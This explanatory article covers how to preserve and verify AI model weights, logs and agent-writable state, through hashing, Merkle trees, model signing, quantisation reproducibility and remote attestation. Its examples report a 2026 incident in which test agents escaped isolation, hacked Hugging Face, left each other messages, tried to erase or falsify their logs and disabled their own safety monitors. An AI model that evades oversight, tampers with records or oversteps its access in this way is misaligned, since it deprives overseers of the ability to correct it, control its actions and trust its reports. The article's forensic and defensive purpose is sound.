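# Tamper-resistant preservation of model weights, logs and agent-writable state

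## What has to be preserved, and who or what might change it

In digital forensics, preserving evidence means keeping it so that an investigator can show it has not been altered, and recording everyone who handled it. For a hard disk, investigators have a well-established routine in which they compute a fingerprint of the contents, store a read-only copy, and log every transfer. An AI system is harder to preserve because its parts are scattered. One company may hold the model, another may hold the records of what it did, and the files it changed may belong to a customer who is still using them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a further difficulty in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. An investigator who has a copy of a disk can examine it again next year, but a provider may update or retire a model between the incident and the inquiry, and then the system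 that caused the harm no longer exists in that form.

Many of the examples below come from a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke out of an isolated environment and into systems run by Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. An agent here is a model run by a harness, the software that passes on the model's tool calls and usually writes its log.

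### Three kinds of object

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that, with the code that runs them, make up a model. A hundred billion weights at two bytes each fill 200 gigabytes. Weights should never change after release, because a developer who improves a model issues a new set. Any difference between the current file and the released one therefore indicates a fault, a substitution or an undeclared update. This makes weights easier to check than logs or agent-writable state, though few parties outside the developer ever hold them.

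Log entries should stay as they were written while new ones keep arriving, so a fingerprint of the whole log goes out of date within seconds. What a log should contain depends on the questions investigators will ask. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. It gives particular weight to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, because this can show how an instruction planted in an email or web page took effect. Public incident databases usually don't include the chain of thought.

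Agent-writable state is everything an agent can change while it works, such as files, databases, saved memory and running processes. It changes constantly and for good reasons, so there is no correct version to compare it with. An investigator can only keep a snapshot, which is a read-only view of the data at one moment. Storage systems can often make snapshots with little copying or extra storage by using copy-on-write, where the snapshot and the live data share each block until that block changes.

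Logs and agent-writable state can look alike. EDRM's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* distinguishes two kinds of text that OpenAI showed at a security conference in 2026: reasoning traces recorded by the tests, and messages that agents had left for one another. Both help to reconstruct events, but the messages were in storage that agents could write to. Any log that an agent could write to would also be agent-writable state, whatever its file name.

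These objects also disappear at different speeds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine layers of evidence, from the working memory of the AI chips, which the next request may overwrite, to the weights and training data. They say investigators should first collect the most fleeting layer they can reach. They also note that the developer usually holds the durable evidence, which is often the best for explaining a cause, while the fleeting evidence survives only if somebody set up recording beforehand.

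### What the copies are for

The most obvious use of preserved weights and logs is investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident and to have complete transcripts or environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In the July inquiry, OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, according to Redwood Research, a safety organisation that worked with METR on it. But the investigators could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, as Senator Josh Hawley complained in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). They could establish much of what the agents did from the transcripts, but could not test whether the same model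 would do it again in a slightly different situation.

OpenAI's technical report states that on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, which was an early sign that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

Checking a disputed test result requires preserving more than the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that a replay may depend on the model version, preprocessing, inference settings, the random seed, retrieved documents, the state of the tools, and the routing of requests between models. Even with all of this preserved, a rerun may not reproduce the original behaviour, because text generation is commonly partly random. A different result on a rerun is therefore weak evidence that the original record was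 false.

Copies also let people undo damage. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended system changes and left the computer unusable. Such a user needs an earlier snapshot.

The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime (Article 12), and other articles cover technical documentation, log retention and the reporting of serious incidents. These obligations take effect in stages, and the EU has since postponed the dates for high-risk systems. Officials can also demand records without such a statute. In September 2026, Hawley directed OpenAI to produce documents on the July incident by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add litigation, mergers and vendor checks as times when somebody must prove how a model behaved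 or where it came from.

### Sources of change

Hardware faults can corrupt data with no attacker involved and no error message. A disk may lose a sector, or a memory chip may flip a bit during a copy. Damage to a weights file may go unnoticed because a model with a few wrong numbers can still load and produce answers.

People destroy evidence by mistake, often while repairing something. In early July 2026, before the intrusion at Hugging Face, the agents' activity brought down an internal OpenAI server. The response team rebuilt it and unintentionally erased the area where agents had been leaving messages, according to Exame's *'Deveríamos ter agido antes', diz OpenAI sobre invasão* (2026). Nobody on the team yet understood what the messages meant. Two weeks later, OpenAI again rebuilt compromised systems, but it also used a controlled process to preserve the agents' publicly accessible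 files before removing them.

An outside intruder who takes over a machine can edit, delete or reorder the entries in its log, or show different versions to different readers. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for recording agents' actions, good record-keeping can protect what the machine wrote before the takeover, but no cryptography can guarantee that what it writes afterwards is true.

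The operator, the organisation that runs the system, holds the passwords, so it can change the records without breaking in. After an incident, it may have reasons to do so. Bindschaedler and colleagues design for this case, and criticise ordinary monitoring tools for assuming that one trusted party both writes and reads the records. A provider that updates a model without announcing it also changes the evidence, even if it doesn't intend to hide anything.

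The newest source of change is the agent itself, using credentials it was given for its job or found. Storage software that checks only credentials will treat an agent's delete command the same as an administrator's. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its models had sometimes tried, unsuccessfully, to erase or modify their own activity logs in internal tests. This statement covers only the attempts OpenAI had observed and the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. MeriTalk reports that METR found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though on a small scale. It can be impossible to determine whether an agent means to deceive. Asymmetric Security, a firm that analysed how OpenAI agents targeted government websites between March and September 2026, could not tell whether the agents' cover-up was deliberate, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI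 agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. Intent matters little for storage design, because the record is lost either way.

### Digests, signatures and Merkle trees

Detecting any of these changes starts with a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any size into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces a 32-byte digest whether the input is one word or 200 gigabytes of weights. The same input always gives the same digest, and a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated one. For example, the words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit when stored on a computer, but their SHA-256 digests begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest as a given one, so a match is strong evidence that two files are identical.

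A digest depends on the exact bytes of the data, so if a program saves the same log entry twice with its fields in a different order, the digests differ even though the content is the same. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid such false alarms by fixing one byte encoding for every entry before they hash it.

A digest alone does not show who computed it, but a digital signature can link it to a signer. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the digest to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that somebody with the private key signed exactly this digest. The signature is reliable evidence of who signed only if the private key stays secret, which is hard to ensure on a machine that agents can attack. In the July incident, agents obtained a signing key from an internal server, and the server accepted credentials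 made with it.

Suppose now that an investigator wants to preserve four files: the two halves of a model's weights (F1 and F2), the harness's log (F3), and an archive of the agent's working folder (F4). The simplest method is a manifest, a list of the files with the digest of each, which the investigator signs as a unit. A Merkle tree arranges the same digests in pairs. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two digests end to end:

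- d1 = H(F1), d2 = H(F2), d3 = H(F3), d4 = H(F4)
- d12 = H(d1 ‖ d2), d34 = H(d3 ‖ d4)
- root = H(d12 ‖ d34)

The investigator signs only the root, 32 bytes that commit to all four files. If someone later alters one character of the log, d3, d34 and the root change, while d1, d2 and d12 stay the same. Recomputing the tree therefore shows that a file was altered and which one.

The tree is also useful when the files are confidential. To show a court that the log belongs to the signed set, the investigator hands over F3, d4 and d12. The court computes d3, then d34, then the root, and compares the root with the signed one, without receiving the weights or the working folder. The list of extra digests is called an inclusion proof. It contains two digests for four files and about twenty for a million, because each level of the tree has half as many digests as the level below. A signed manifest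 works nearly as well for four files, but the tree's added complexity is worthwhile for logs with many thousands of entries.

### Five properties of a preserved copy

A preserved copy has integrity if it hasn't changed since it was preserved, and authenticity if it comes from its claimed source. Suppose an auditor downloads a weights file and finds that it matches the digest on the same web page. The download is intact, but an impostor could have posted both the file and the digest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar problem for a regulator that has saved transcripts of a harmful system. The regulator can keep the transcripts intact indefinitely, but has only the provider's word for which model version produced them. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software and data it has loaded, could provide part of the evidence linking the transcripts to a model version.

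Neither property makes a record true. If a compromised machine writes a false entry and signs it, the entry will pass every later check.

Completeness means that every relevant event was recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues list it as an explicit non-goal because their recorder can protect only the events that reach it. METR (2026) encountered a mild form of this problem when its investigators noted limits in the completeness of the transcripts they had received. OpenAI provided a more comprehensive set on 15 and 16 August. Even if every transcript in the earlier set was genuine and unaltered, the set had gaps. Sometimes no fuller set exists. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI has seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

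Availability means that someone who needs the copy can obtain and read it. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the operator regularly deposits an anchor, a digest of the log's current state, on a public blockchain that the operator does not control. If the operator then loses the log, the anchor survives but is nearly useless, because the log cannot be restored from a 32-byte digest. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that storing and disclosing the records needs a separate arrangement.

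Independence describes how several copies relate to each other. An administrator might keep three copies of a model's weights in three folders of one cloud account. All three match the signed digest and anyone with access can read them, but one stolen password is enough to delete them all. They share a failure domain, the set of copies that a single fault, command or credential can destroy. Independent copies can still be impossible to verify. If two companies on different continents hold copies of a log that differ in one entry, and nobody kept a digest from the time of recording, there is no way to tell from the copies alone which one is right.

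### Detecting a change and preventing one

A record is tamper-evident if people can detect an alteration, though nothing prevents it, as with a medicine bottle that has a paper seal. It is tamper-resistant if permissions, hardware or storage rules make alteration difficult, as a locked cabinet does for the papers inside.

A signed Merkle root can reveal that a log has changed, but it cannot restore the original. Anyone with write access can still overwrite the log, and the change will be detected only if the root is stored where the culprit cannot reach it and someone checks the log against it.

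OpenAI restricted access to the model behind the July attack. It isolated the affected checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) in restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations. This makes later tampering harder, but it doesn't reveal whether anything had changed before the move. To check that, an investigator would need a digest from an earlier date. Removing copies also leaves fewer places from which to steal the model, but fewer copies to restore it from if the restricted storage fails.

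In practice custodians need both write-once storage to prevent changes and digests to detect them. For an organisation's internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain (a log in which each entry contains the digest of the one before) on write-once storage sufficient. How fully custodians can apply the two methods depends on the object. They can lock released weights and check them against a single digest indefinitely. They can lock a log's existing entries but must leave the end open for new ones. They cannot lock live agent-writable state, because the agent has to write to it to work, so they have to protect snapshots of it instead and store them where the agent cannot reach them with any credential it holds or might find.

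## Freezing and signing model weights

Released weights tend to be shared more widely than logs or working files. For example, one team trains an open model, a hub such as Hugging Face stores it, a volunteer converts it to a smaller format, and a company that has never dealt with the original developer builds it into a product. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) argues that this supply chain carries serious risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. An attacker may replace a model with malware, or a developer may train one with a vulnerable version of a software framework or on poisoned or restricted data. The paper proposes Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software, which publishers could use to sign models and prove properties of their datasets.

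*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing on a model hub indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developer intended during training.

### Sealing a release

The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. To sign a model whose weights fill, for example, 100 files, called shards, a developer first gathers everything that shapes the model's behaviour into one folder. Besides the shards, this includes the configuration file (which gives the number and size of the layers), the tokenizer (which turns text into numbers) and the chat template (which arranges a conversation in the form the model expects).

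The signing program computes a digest of each file and lists the file names and digests in a manifest. It writes the manifest in a fixed form, so that the same folder gives the same bytes on any machine, and then signs it. It can also compute a root digest, which other documents can use as a short name for the whole release. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, recommends one signed manifest rather than a signature for each file, because separate signatures can become inconsistent with each other and require users to run many more checks.

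The signature goes into a separate file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, explains that this lets people verify a model without modifying or repackaging it. An intruder who can write to the model's folder cannot forge the developer's signature, but can delete it or substitute their own, so the developer should keep another copy of the signature file elsewhere.

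Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature and confirms that the organisation trusts the signer. It then recomputes the files' digests and compares them with those in the manifest. If any digest differs, verification fails. A user who needs only some of the files, such as the weights in one of several formats, can check just those. The software should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, because checking only the listed files would miss an added one.

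Publishers often sign only part of the model folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other supporting files that the signature did not cover, while the signed weights stayed intact. Signing the whole folder and verifying it at the time of use blocks this attack.

CoSAI advises developers to sign model weights as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter them before publication, and to sign them again at publication. Users should verify a model after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory.

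### Whose key signs the manifest

OMS lets the publisher choose the key. An ordinary key pair requires no outside service, but users need another way to verify that the public key is genuine. Anyone who steals the private key can sign false releases, and investigators may struggle to tell which signatures came before the theft.

Organisational certificates make it easier to tell who owns a key. A certificate authority signs a statement that a public key belongs to, say, the release team at a company. Users who trust the authority can check signatures from every team it has certified, and the authority can revoke a certificate if a key leaks. But each team still has to guard a private key for months or years.

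Sigstore avoids long-lived keys, and its paper *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for a model. The training pipeline proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity and lasts only long enough to sign one model. The certificate and signature go into a transparency log, a public record in which later changes can be detected. The pipeline stores the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model, so users can verify the signature long after the certificate expires. A company can also watch the log for models that a rogue insider signed in its name.

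A thief who steals a Sigstore key after the signing gains little from it. However, an intruder or agent that controls the training pipeline can request a certificate in the pipeline's name and produce a valid signature. Developers therefore need to protect the account or pipeline, and the log helps only if someone reads it. Developers who don't want to disclose unreleased models can run a private Sigstore service, which OMS supports, but outsiders then have to trust a log that the developer controls.

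Sigstore also does not record how a file reached its user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that if a publisher uploads the same signed file to two registries, the signatures are identical. To find out where a company obtained its copy, an investigator will have to look at download records.

Whichever signing method a publisher chooses, an archive should store the signature along with the public key or certificates and dated proof of the signing, because the website that supplied them may not last as long as the weights.

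### The time needed to hash a large model

Signing a digest takes a fraction of a second, but reading and hashing the weights takes much longer. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each occupies 2 TB. At 1 GB/s, hashing it as a single stream takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If the developer splits the weights into 100 shards of 20 GB and hashes them all in parallel at that rate, the job takes about 20 seconds, but the storage must supply 100 GB/s in total. If the storage can supply only 10 GB/s, the job takes 200 seconds, however many processors are free.

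A half-hour delay is acceptable once, at release, but it is more of a problem for a company that wants to check its models every time a server starts. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that an organisation with 10,000 model variants averaging 50 GB would need 50 to 100 hours to check them one after another on an ordinary processor, which implies a speed of roughly 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s.

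They also warn that if the main processor checks the weights before sending them to the GPU, the chip that runs the model, an intruder may be able to change them between the check and the model run. Hashing the weights on the GPU itself would narrow this gap.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, built and measured such a system. Their program divides the weights in GPU memory into blocks of 8,192 bytes and has thousands of threads hash the blocks at the same time. It then combines the digests in a Merkle tree. The layers of a model usually lie scattered across GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of reading them:

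- Copying all the layers into one continuous area before hashing. This doubles the memory needed.
- Hashing each layer separately. This gives a digest for every layer but was usually the slowest, especially for models with many small layers.
- Hashing the layers where they lie, with a lookup table that directs each thread to its block. This was usually the fastest and required only 54 MB of extra memory for a model of 8.6 GB.

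The largest model they tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. That is about 0.33 GB/s, and at that speed the 2 TB model above would take 100 minutes.

The largest speedup on the GPU was 269 times, for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA3. With SHA-256, which OMS signatures commonly use, the speedup on the same GPU ranged from 1.1 to 30 times, depending on the model and how memory was read. It was smaller because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the speedup for GPT2-XL with SHA-256 reached 52 times.

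Splitting the work across processor cores would capture part of these large gains, because the baseline is a processor that hashes the model as one stream. A trillion-parameter model is about 600 times larger than GPT2-XL and would have to be spread over many GPUs, which Gan and Ghodsi did not test. Spoczynski and Melara claim a reduction from minutes to seconds for a 100 GB model, though the connection between main memory and the GPU limits the speedup. At the 32 GB/s they give for a current connection, transferring 100 GB takes at least three seconds and 2 TB about a minute.

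Gan and Ghodsi's method uses a tree to compute a digest of the weights in GPU memory. This digest will not match an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the file on disk, even if both are of the same model, so archivists should record the method and block size with the digest.

### What a valid signature leaves open

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of statement that a developer can sign: that a model has a certain digest, that a certain process and certain inputs produced it, and that it has some property, such as a score on a test. In each case the user has to decide whether to trust the signer, because a false test score can carry a valid signature. The signature's main value is that the developer cannot easily deny having made the claim.

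A signature is not evidence of sound training, because a developer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the result in good faith. It also does not show that the model is safe. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and that developers need to test for these separately. A valid signature can rule out a substitution after signing, so if a signed model behaved badly, investigators can turn to its training, its instructions or the harness around it.

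### Quantised and fine-tuned copies

People who run open models on their own computers typically don't use the weights the developer signed. They use a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of 16, so that the model fits into ordinary memory. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy. They can sign it, but their signature shows only who made the copy, and someone who had tampered with the weights could sign them just as easily.

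An independent checker could repeat the quantisation from the original weights and compare digests. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined how often this is possible for the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a format for running models locally. They excluded two that had no weights file, and none of the remaining 198 recorded everything their check required. For 148 of them, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available, but neither the files nor their descriptions recorded the compiler, processor type and settings used to make the quantised copy.

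The figure is zero partly because the format has no field for these details. Liu and Tsai still reproduced some of the files by trying likely settings, and they estimate that a checker could reproduce at least three of the 198 by guessing.

The missing details matter because they change the stored numbers. GGUF quantisation commonly divides weights into small blocks and searches for the scale that lets a few small whole numbers represent each block with the least error. The software may calculate a × b + c with one rounding at the end or with a rounding after each operation, depending on how it was compiled. To three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 comes to 0.0021 with one rounding and to 0 with two. Such a tiny difference can make the search choose another scale, which also changes the numbers in the block.

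The descriptions also named only a general type of quantisation, omitting that the publisher had kept some parts of certain models at higher precision. The table shows how both omissions affected the 4-bit copy of one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. It gives the number of the model's 335 tensors (arrays of numbers) that matched the published file exactly.

| How Liu and Tsai compiled the software | Published description only | With the exact recipe |
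|---|---|---|
| ARM processor, default settings | 140 | 193 |
| ARM processor, single rounding switched off | 260 | 335 |
| x86 processor | 260 | 335 |

With both missing details supplied, seven of the eight files tested across four repositories were reproducible on an x86 machine and five on an ARM machine. The file that was not reproducible on either came from an older version of the software that adapts itself to the machine it is compiled on.

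Calibration was another obstacle. Many quantised copies depend on a calibration file, which records statistics about which weights matter most. The publisher collects these by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai repeated this step for Qwen3.5-0.8B with the same text and software version, and none of the 186 sets of values exactly matched the published ones. Using their own statistics instead changed 141 of the 335 tensors. An archive therefore needs the calibration file itself, not just the text used to produce it.

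Users would hardly notice most of these differences. In one comparison, copies made with and without the single rounding had perplexities, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 10.744 and 10.750. But if two legitimate copies have different digests, a checker has no single correct digest to compare against. A test that accepts small differences can miss tampering. Liu and Tsai found that evenly spread tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as normal variation, and that their test missed a targeted edit. Exact reproduction avoids that problem, but it doesn't help if the original is malicious. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare weights that seem harmless until someone quantises them, and a faithful rebuild will then reproduce the harmful copy.

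Sharif (2026) proposes in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that whoever quantises a model should sign a record containing digests of the original, the quantised copy and the quantisation tool, plus the error introduced in each layer. This would give investigators a named person or company to question. Liu and Tsai object that a digest of the tool identifies it but doesn't describe how to rebuild it on another machine, and that a careful edit could stay within the permitted errors. Sharif's text is an individual proposal to the body that develops internet standards and has no official standing. The March version expired on 2 October 2026.

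Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, is even harder to check by repetition, because a checker would need the new data and have to rerun the training under closely matching conditions. CoSAI asks anyone who makes a derivative model to give it a new signature, and describes chains of signatures that link each model to the one before. These links are still claims by the signers, but separate digests for each layer, as in Gan and Ghodsi's system, can provide some direct evidence. If the fine-tuning changed only the last few layers, the digests of the other layers should still match those of the original model.

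After an incident, investigators need the exact file that ran. If that file was a quantised or fine-tuned copy, the signed original from the developer's website is not a substitute.

### How widely developers sign models in 2026

Some large publishers now sign their models routinely. According to CoSAI, every model that NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature. Nobody seems to have published the share of models that are signed across the major hubs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that open hubs rarely have signatures over a complete bundle, because people treat templates and configuration files as freely editable code.

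Signature checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies deliver models to their servers, finds that companies still enforce signature checks manually when they download models. One exception is a tool from the Sigstore project that verifies a model before the program serving it can start. Red Hat, a business software company, includes a version in its products, but it applies only to workloads that an administrator has labelled.

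If a company ran a model without checking its signature but kept the files, an investigator can still check them against the signature after an incident to find out whether they were the publisher's release.

### Promises to keep retired models

Developers regularly withdraw models, and a signature is of little use once the weights are gone. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) is the clearest public promise to keep them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that Anthropic deploys for "significant internal use" after making it. Anthropic will also keep a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model about its development and use.

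Anthropic's stated reasons for keeping model weights include safety, research, users' attachment to models and the models' possible welfare, but not evidence for investigations. This affects the scope of its commitment, which does not cover a checkpoint that misbehaves during a test and is never released publicly or put to significant internal use. The July incident at OpenAI showed that investigators may need such a checkpoint.

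In this commitment, Anthropic does not promise any verification, such as publishing digests, signing the stored weights, testing whether they still load or letting an outsider inspect them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* goes further on access. The company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. It did not commit to do the same for every model. Outsiders can therefore still query Claude Opus 3 for research, but they cannot confirm from its answers that the weights are unchanged.

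Others have asked for stronger promises. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but leave its API unchanged for the time being. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user on OpenAI's forum asks the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights after a model is retired.

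Developers could make such promises checkable without publishing the weights. On the day of release, a developer would publish the signed root of a Merkle tree over the model. An auditor could later pick blocks at random and ask for each one with its inclusion proof. If 1% of the blocks were missing or altered, 300 random requests would have a 95% chance of revealing it, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. For a 2 TB model in blocks of 8,192 bytes, the requested blocks and proofs would total less than 3 MB. Passing this check would show that the developer still had nearly all of the data it had committed to, but showing that customers had used those weights would require evidence from the servers that ran the model.

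### What old weights need in order to run

Anthropic says keeping the weights preserves its ability to make past models available again, which also depends on other files and equipment. The weights are numbers with labels, and the inference code determines which calculations to perform with them. Developers often write this code for one family of models and stop maintaining it when they move on to another. An archive should hold the exact version of the code used with the model, preferably as both source and compiled program, because Liu and Tsai's results show that compiling the same source differently can change its numerical output.

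The numerical libraries beneath that code matter for a similar reason. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A new library may split a long sum differently across a chip. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which word the model outputs when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

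A developer's hidden instructions, the chat template and the tool descriptions can all change a model's answer, and the developer may revise them many times while the weights stay the same. Each version therefore needs a date so that investigators can match it to the incident. Investigators also need the inference settings and random seed.

Hardware is the hardest part to preserve. A large model may be set up for a certain number of GPUs with a certain amount of memory, and code written for one generation of chips may not run on the next. Some models store weights in compact number formats that only certain chips handle directly. Engineers can usually convert the weights or imitate the old chip in software, but the result may be slow and differ slightly from the original. Keeping a few of the old machines helps, but they will eventually fail.

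The best test of an archive is to start the model. A commenter on a copy of Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* on the online forum LessWrong suggested restarting old models from time to time. The commenter thought the computing cost would be negligible unless the supporting software was hard to install. That difficulty is itself a good reason to restart them. If the developer saves a set of prompts and the model's answers on the day of retirement, engineers can run the same prompts every year and compare the answers. They would then find a missing library or an incompatible driver while people who know how to replace it still work for the developer.

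## Proving which weights are running

A valid signature on a file does not show which model answered a query, because the server may have loaded a different file. A user of a hosted model gets back only text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that could save a provider money and that users could easily miss: switching to a smaller model when servers are busy, storing the weights at lower precision, dropping the early part of a long conversation, or returning a saved answer to a similar question.

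Investigators who have genuine transcripts and a signed checkpoint still need to show that the checkpoint produced the transcripts. Providers can create better evidence by running the model on hardware that signs statements about what it has loaded, by recording enough of the computation for someone to repeat parts of it, or by producing a mathematical proof that the output came from those weights. All three methods require preparation before the incident.

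### Remote attestation

Remote attestation depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode that isolates a program so that other software, including the operating system, cannot read or change its memory. The processor uses a secret key to sign statements about the program, and its maker publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a server is running a model whose developer has published a signed manifest:

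1. The auditor sends the server a nonce, a fresh random number.
2. The processor computes a digest of the software loaded into the TEE, called a measurement.
3. That software reads the weights and computes their digest.
4. The software passes the weights' digest and the nonce to the processor, which signs them together with the measurement.
5. The auditor checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the published value for the serving software and the weights' digest with the manifest.

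Without the nonce, a provider could load the right model once, save the signed statement, and send it to every later auditor while running something else. The server usually measures the software and hashes the weights at startup, and signs the results only after receiving the nonce.

The processor's signature covers the software that started in the TEE and any short piece of data the software supplied. It does not cover the weights directly, so the digest of them in the statement is only as reliable as the code that computed it. The GPU has its own key, certified by the GPU's manufacturer. Its statement shows that the chip is genuine, which firmware it has, and that its protected mode is on, but does not identify the model in its memory.

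The serving code has to connect these statements to the model. It hashes the weights, copies them to the GPU, sends the prompts and returns the answers. The two hardware signatures show that a known program is running on genuine chips, but someone has to read the program's source code to learn whether it computes with the weights it hashed.

The link between the processor and the GPU also needs protection. Spoczynski and Melara designed a system that hashes weights on the GPU, but in 2025 they could not yet offer hardware attestation. They were waiting for TDX Connect, an Intel specification for a direct secure channel between a TEE and a GPU.

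Attestation shows little about the past unless somebody collected signed statements at the time. An investigator who sends a nonce in October learns which weights the server holds then, but not which it held in July. The collector could derive each nonce from a public random value issued that day and deposit a digest of the signed statement with an outside party soon afterwards, so that a later reader can tell roughly when the processor signed it.

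### Hashing once at startup

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) extends attestation from the loaded model to its individual answers. The design lets people who do not trust each other question a model about confidential documents without the server's owner seeing them. Duddu and He tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, both in protected mode.

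The software hashes the weights once, at startup, which took between 58 and 65 seconds on average. Hashing again before every answer would be impractical at that speed, so the design reuses the startup digest. The TEE signs this statement about the weights:

σ_M = Sign(H(weights), nonce)

For each answer y, it then signs a second statement:

σ_inf = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, y), nonce)

Here π is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and σ_in is a similar signed statement about the user's input. If someone later changes the answer, the prompt or the claimed model, the hash no longer matches the signature. If the operator keeps the prompt secret, the verifier needs a published commitment to π.

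Getting a signature from the processor is slow compared with ordinary signing. Duddu and He therefore have the TEE create its own signing key, which the processor attests to once. In a question-answering test, processor signatures added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time, and signatures from the TEE's own key added 0.003% to 0.005%. These figures exclude the startup hash and the overhead of running in a TEE, which was under 7% in earlier benchmarks that Duddu and He cite.

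This method assumes that the weights in memory do not change after the startup check. If they do, the software keeps attaching the old digest to answers from the changed weights. Duddu and He rely on the TEE's isolation to prevent this. Isolation keeps other software out, but it doesn't stop memory faults, and the serving code must be able to write to memory to load the model.

For input data too large to keep in protected memory, their design checks each piece against its digest when the software reads it. Doing the same for weights would close the gap but take far longer, because most models of this size use nearly all their weights for every word they generate. At the speed of the startup check, this would take about a minute per word.

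### Repeating parts of the computation

Training is harder to protect this way because it needs much more memory than answering questions. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model but may not see its weights. The test machine allowed a TEE at most 16 GB of memory, while the weights alone of a model with 14 billion parameters take up 28 GB at two bytes each. AFTUNE therefore runs the work on ordinary GPUs, records evidence, and repeats small parts in a TEE afterwards.

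The provider divides training into blocks, each covering, for example, four layers of the model for eight training steps. At the edges of each block, it saves the activations that layers pass forward and the gradients they pass back, which guide the weight updates. It also periodically saves the weights and the optimiser's working data. It keeps all of this in its own storage and sends the customer only digests. When the model answers questions, the provider records only the activations at the edges of layer groups.

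The customer picks blocks to check, ideally after the provider has sent every digest, so that the provider cannot tamper only with blocks it knows will not be checked. A TEE at the provider loads a chosen block's weights and inputs and confirms that they match the digests. It then repeats the calculation, compares the result with the recorded output, and tells the customer only whether the block passed.

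The provider computed these digests itself, so they are not trustworthy on their own. However, each block's output is the next block's input, and the provider has committed to both with the same digest. The chain starts from data the provider cannot freely choose: the base model's digest, which it published before the contract, and the customer's training data. A false value anywhere should therefore cause a mismatch in some block, but the customer will only see it if they check that block.

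#### Why the check needs a tolerance

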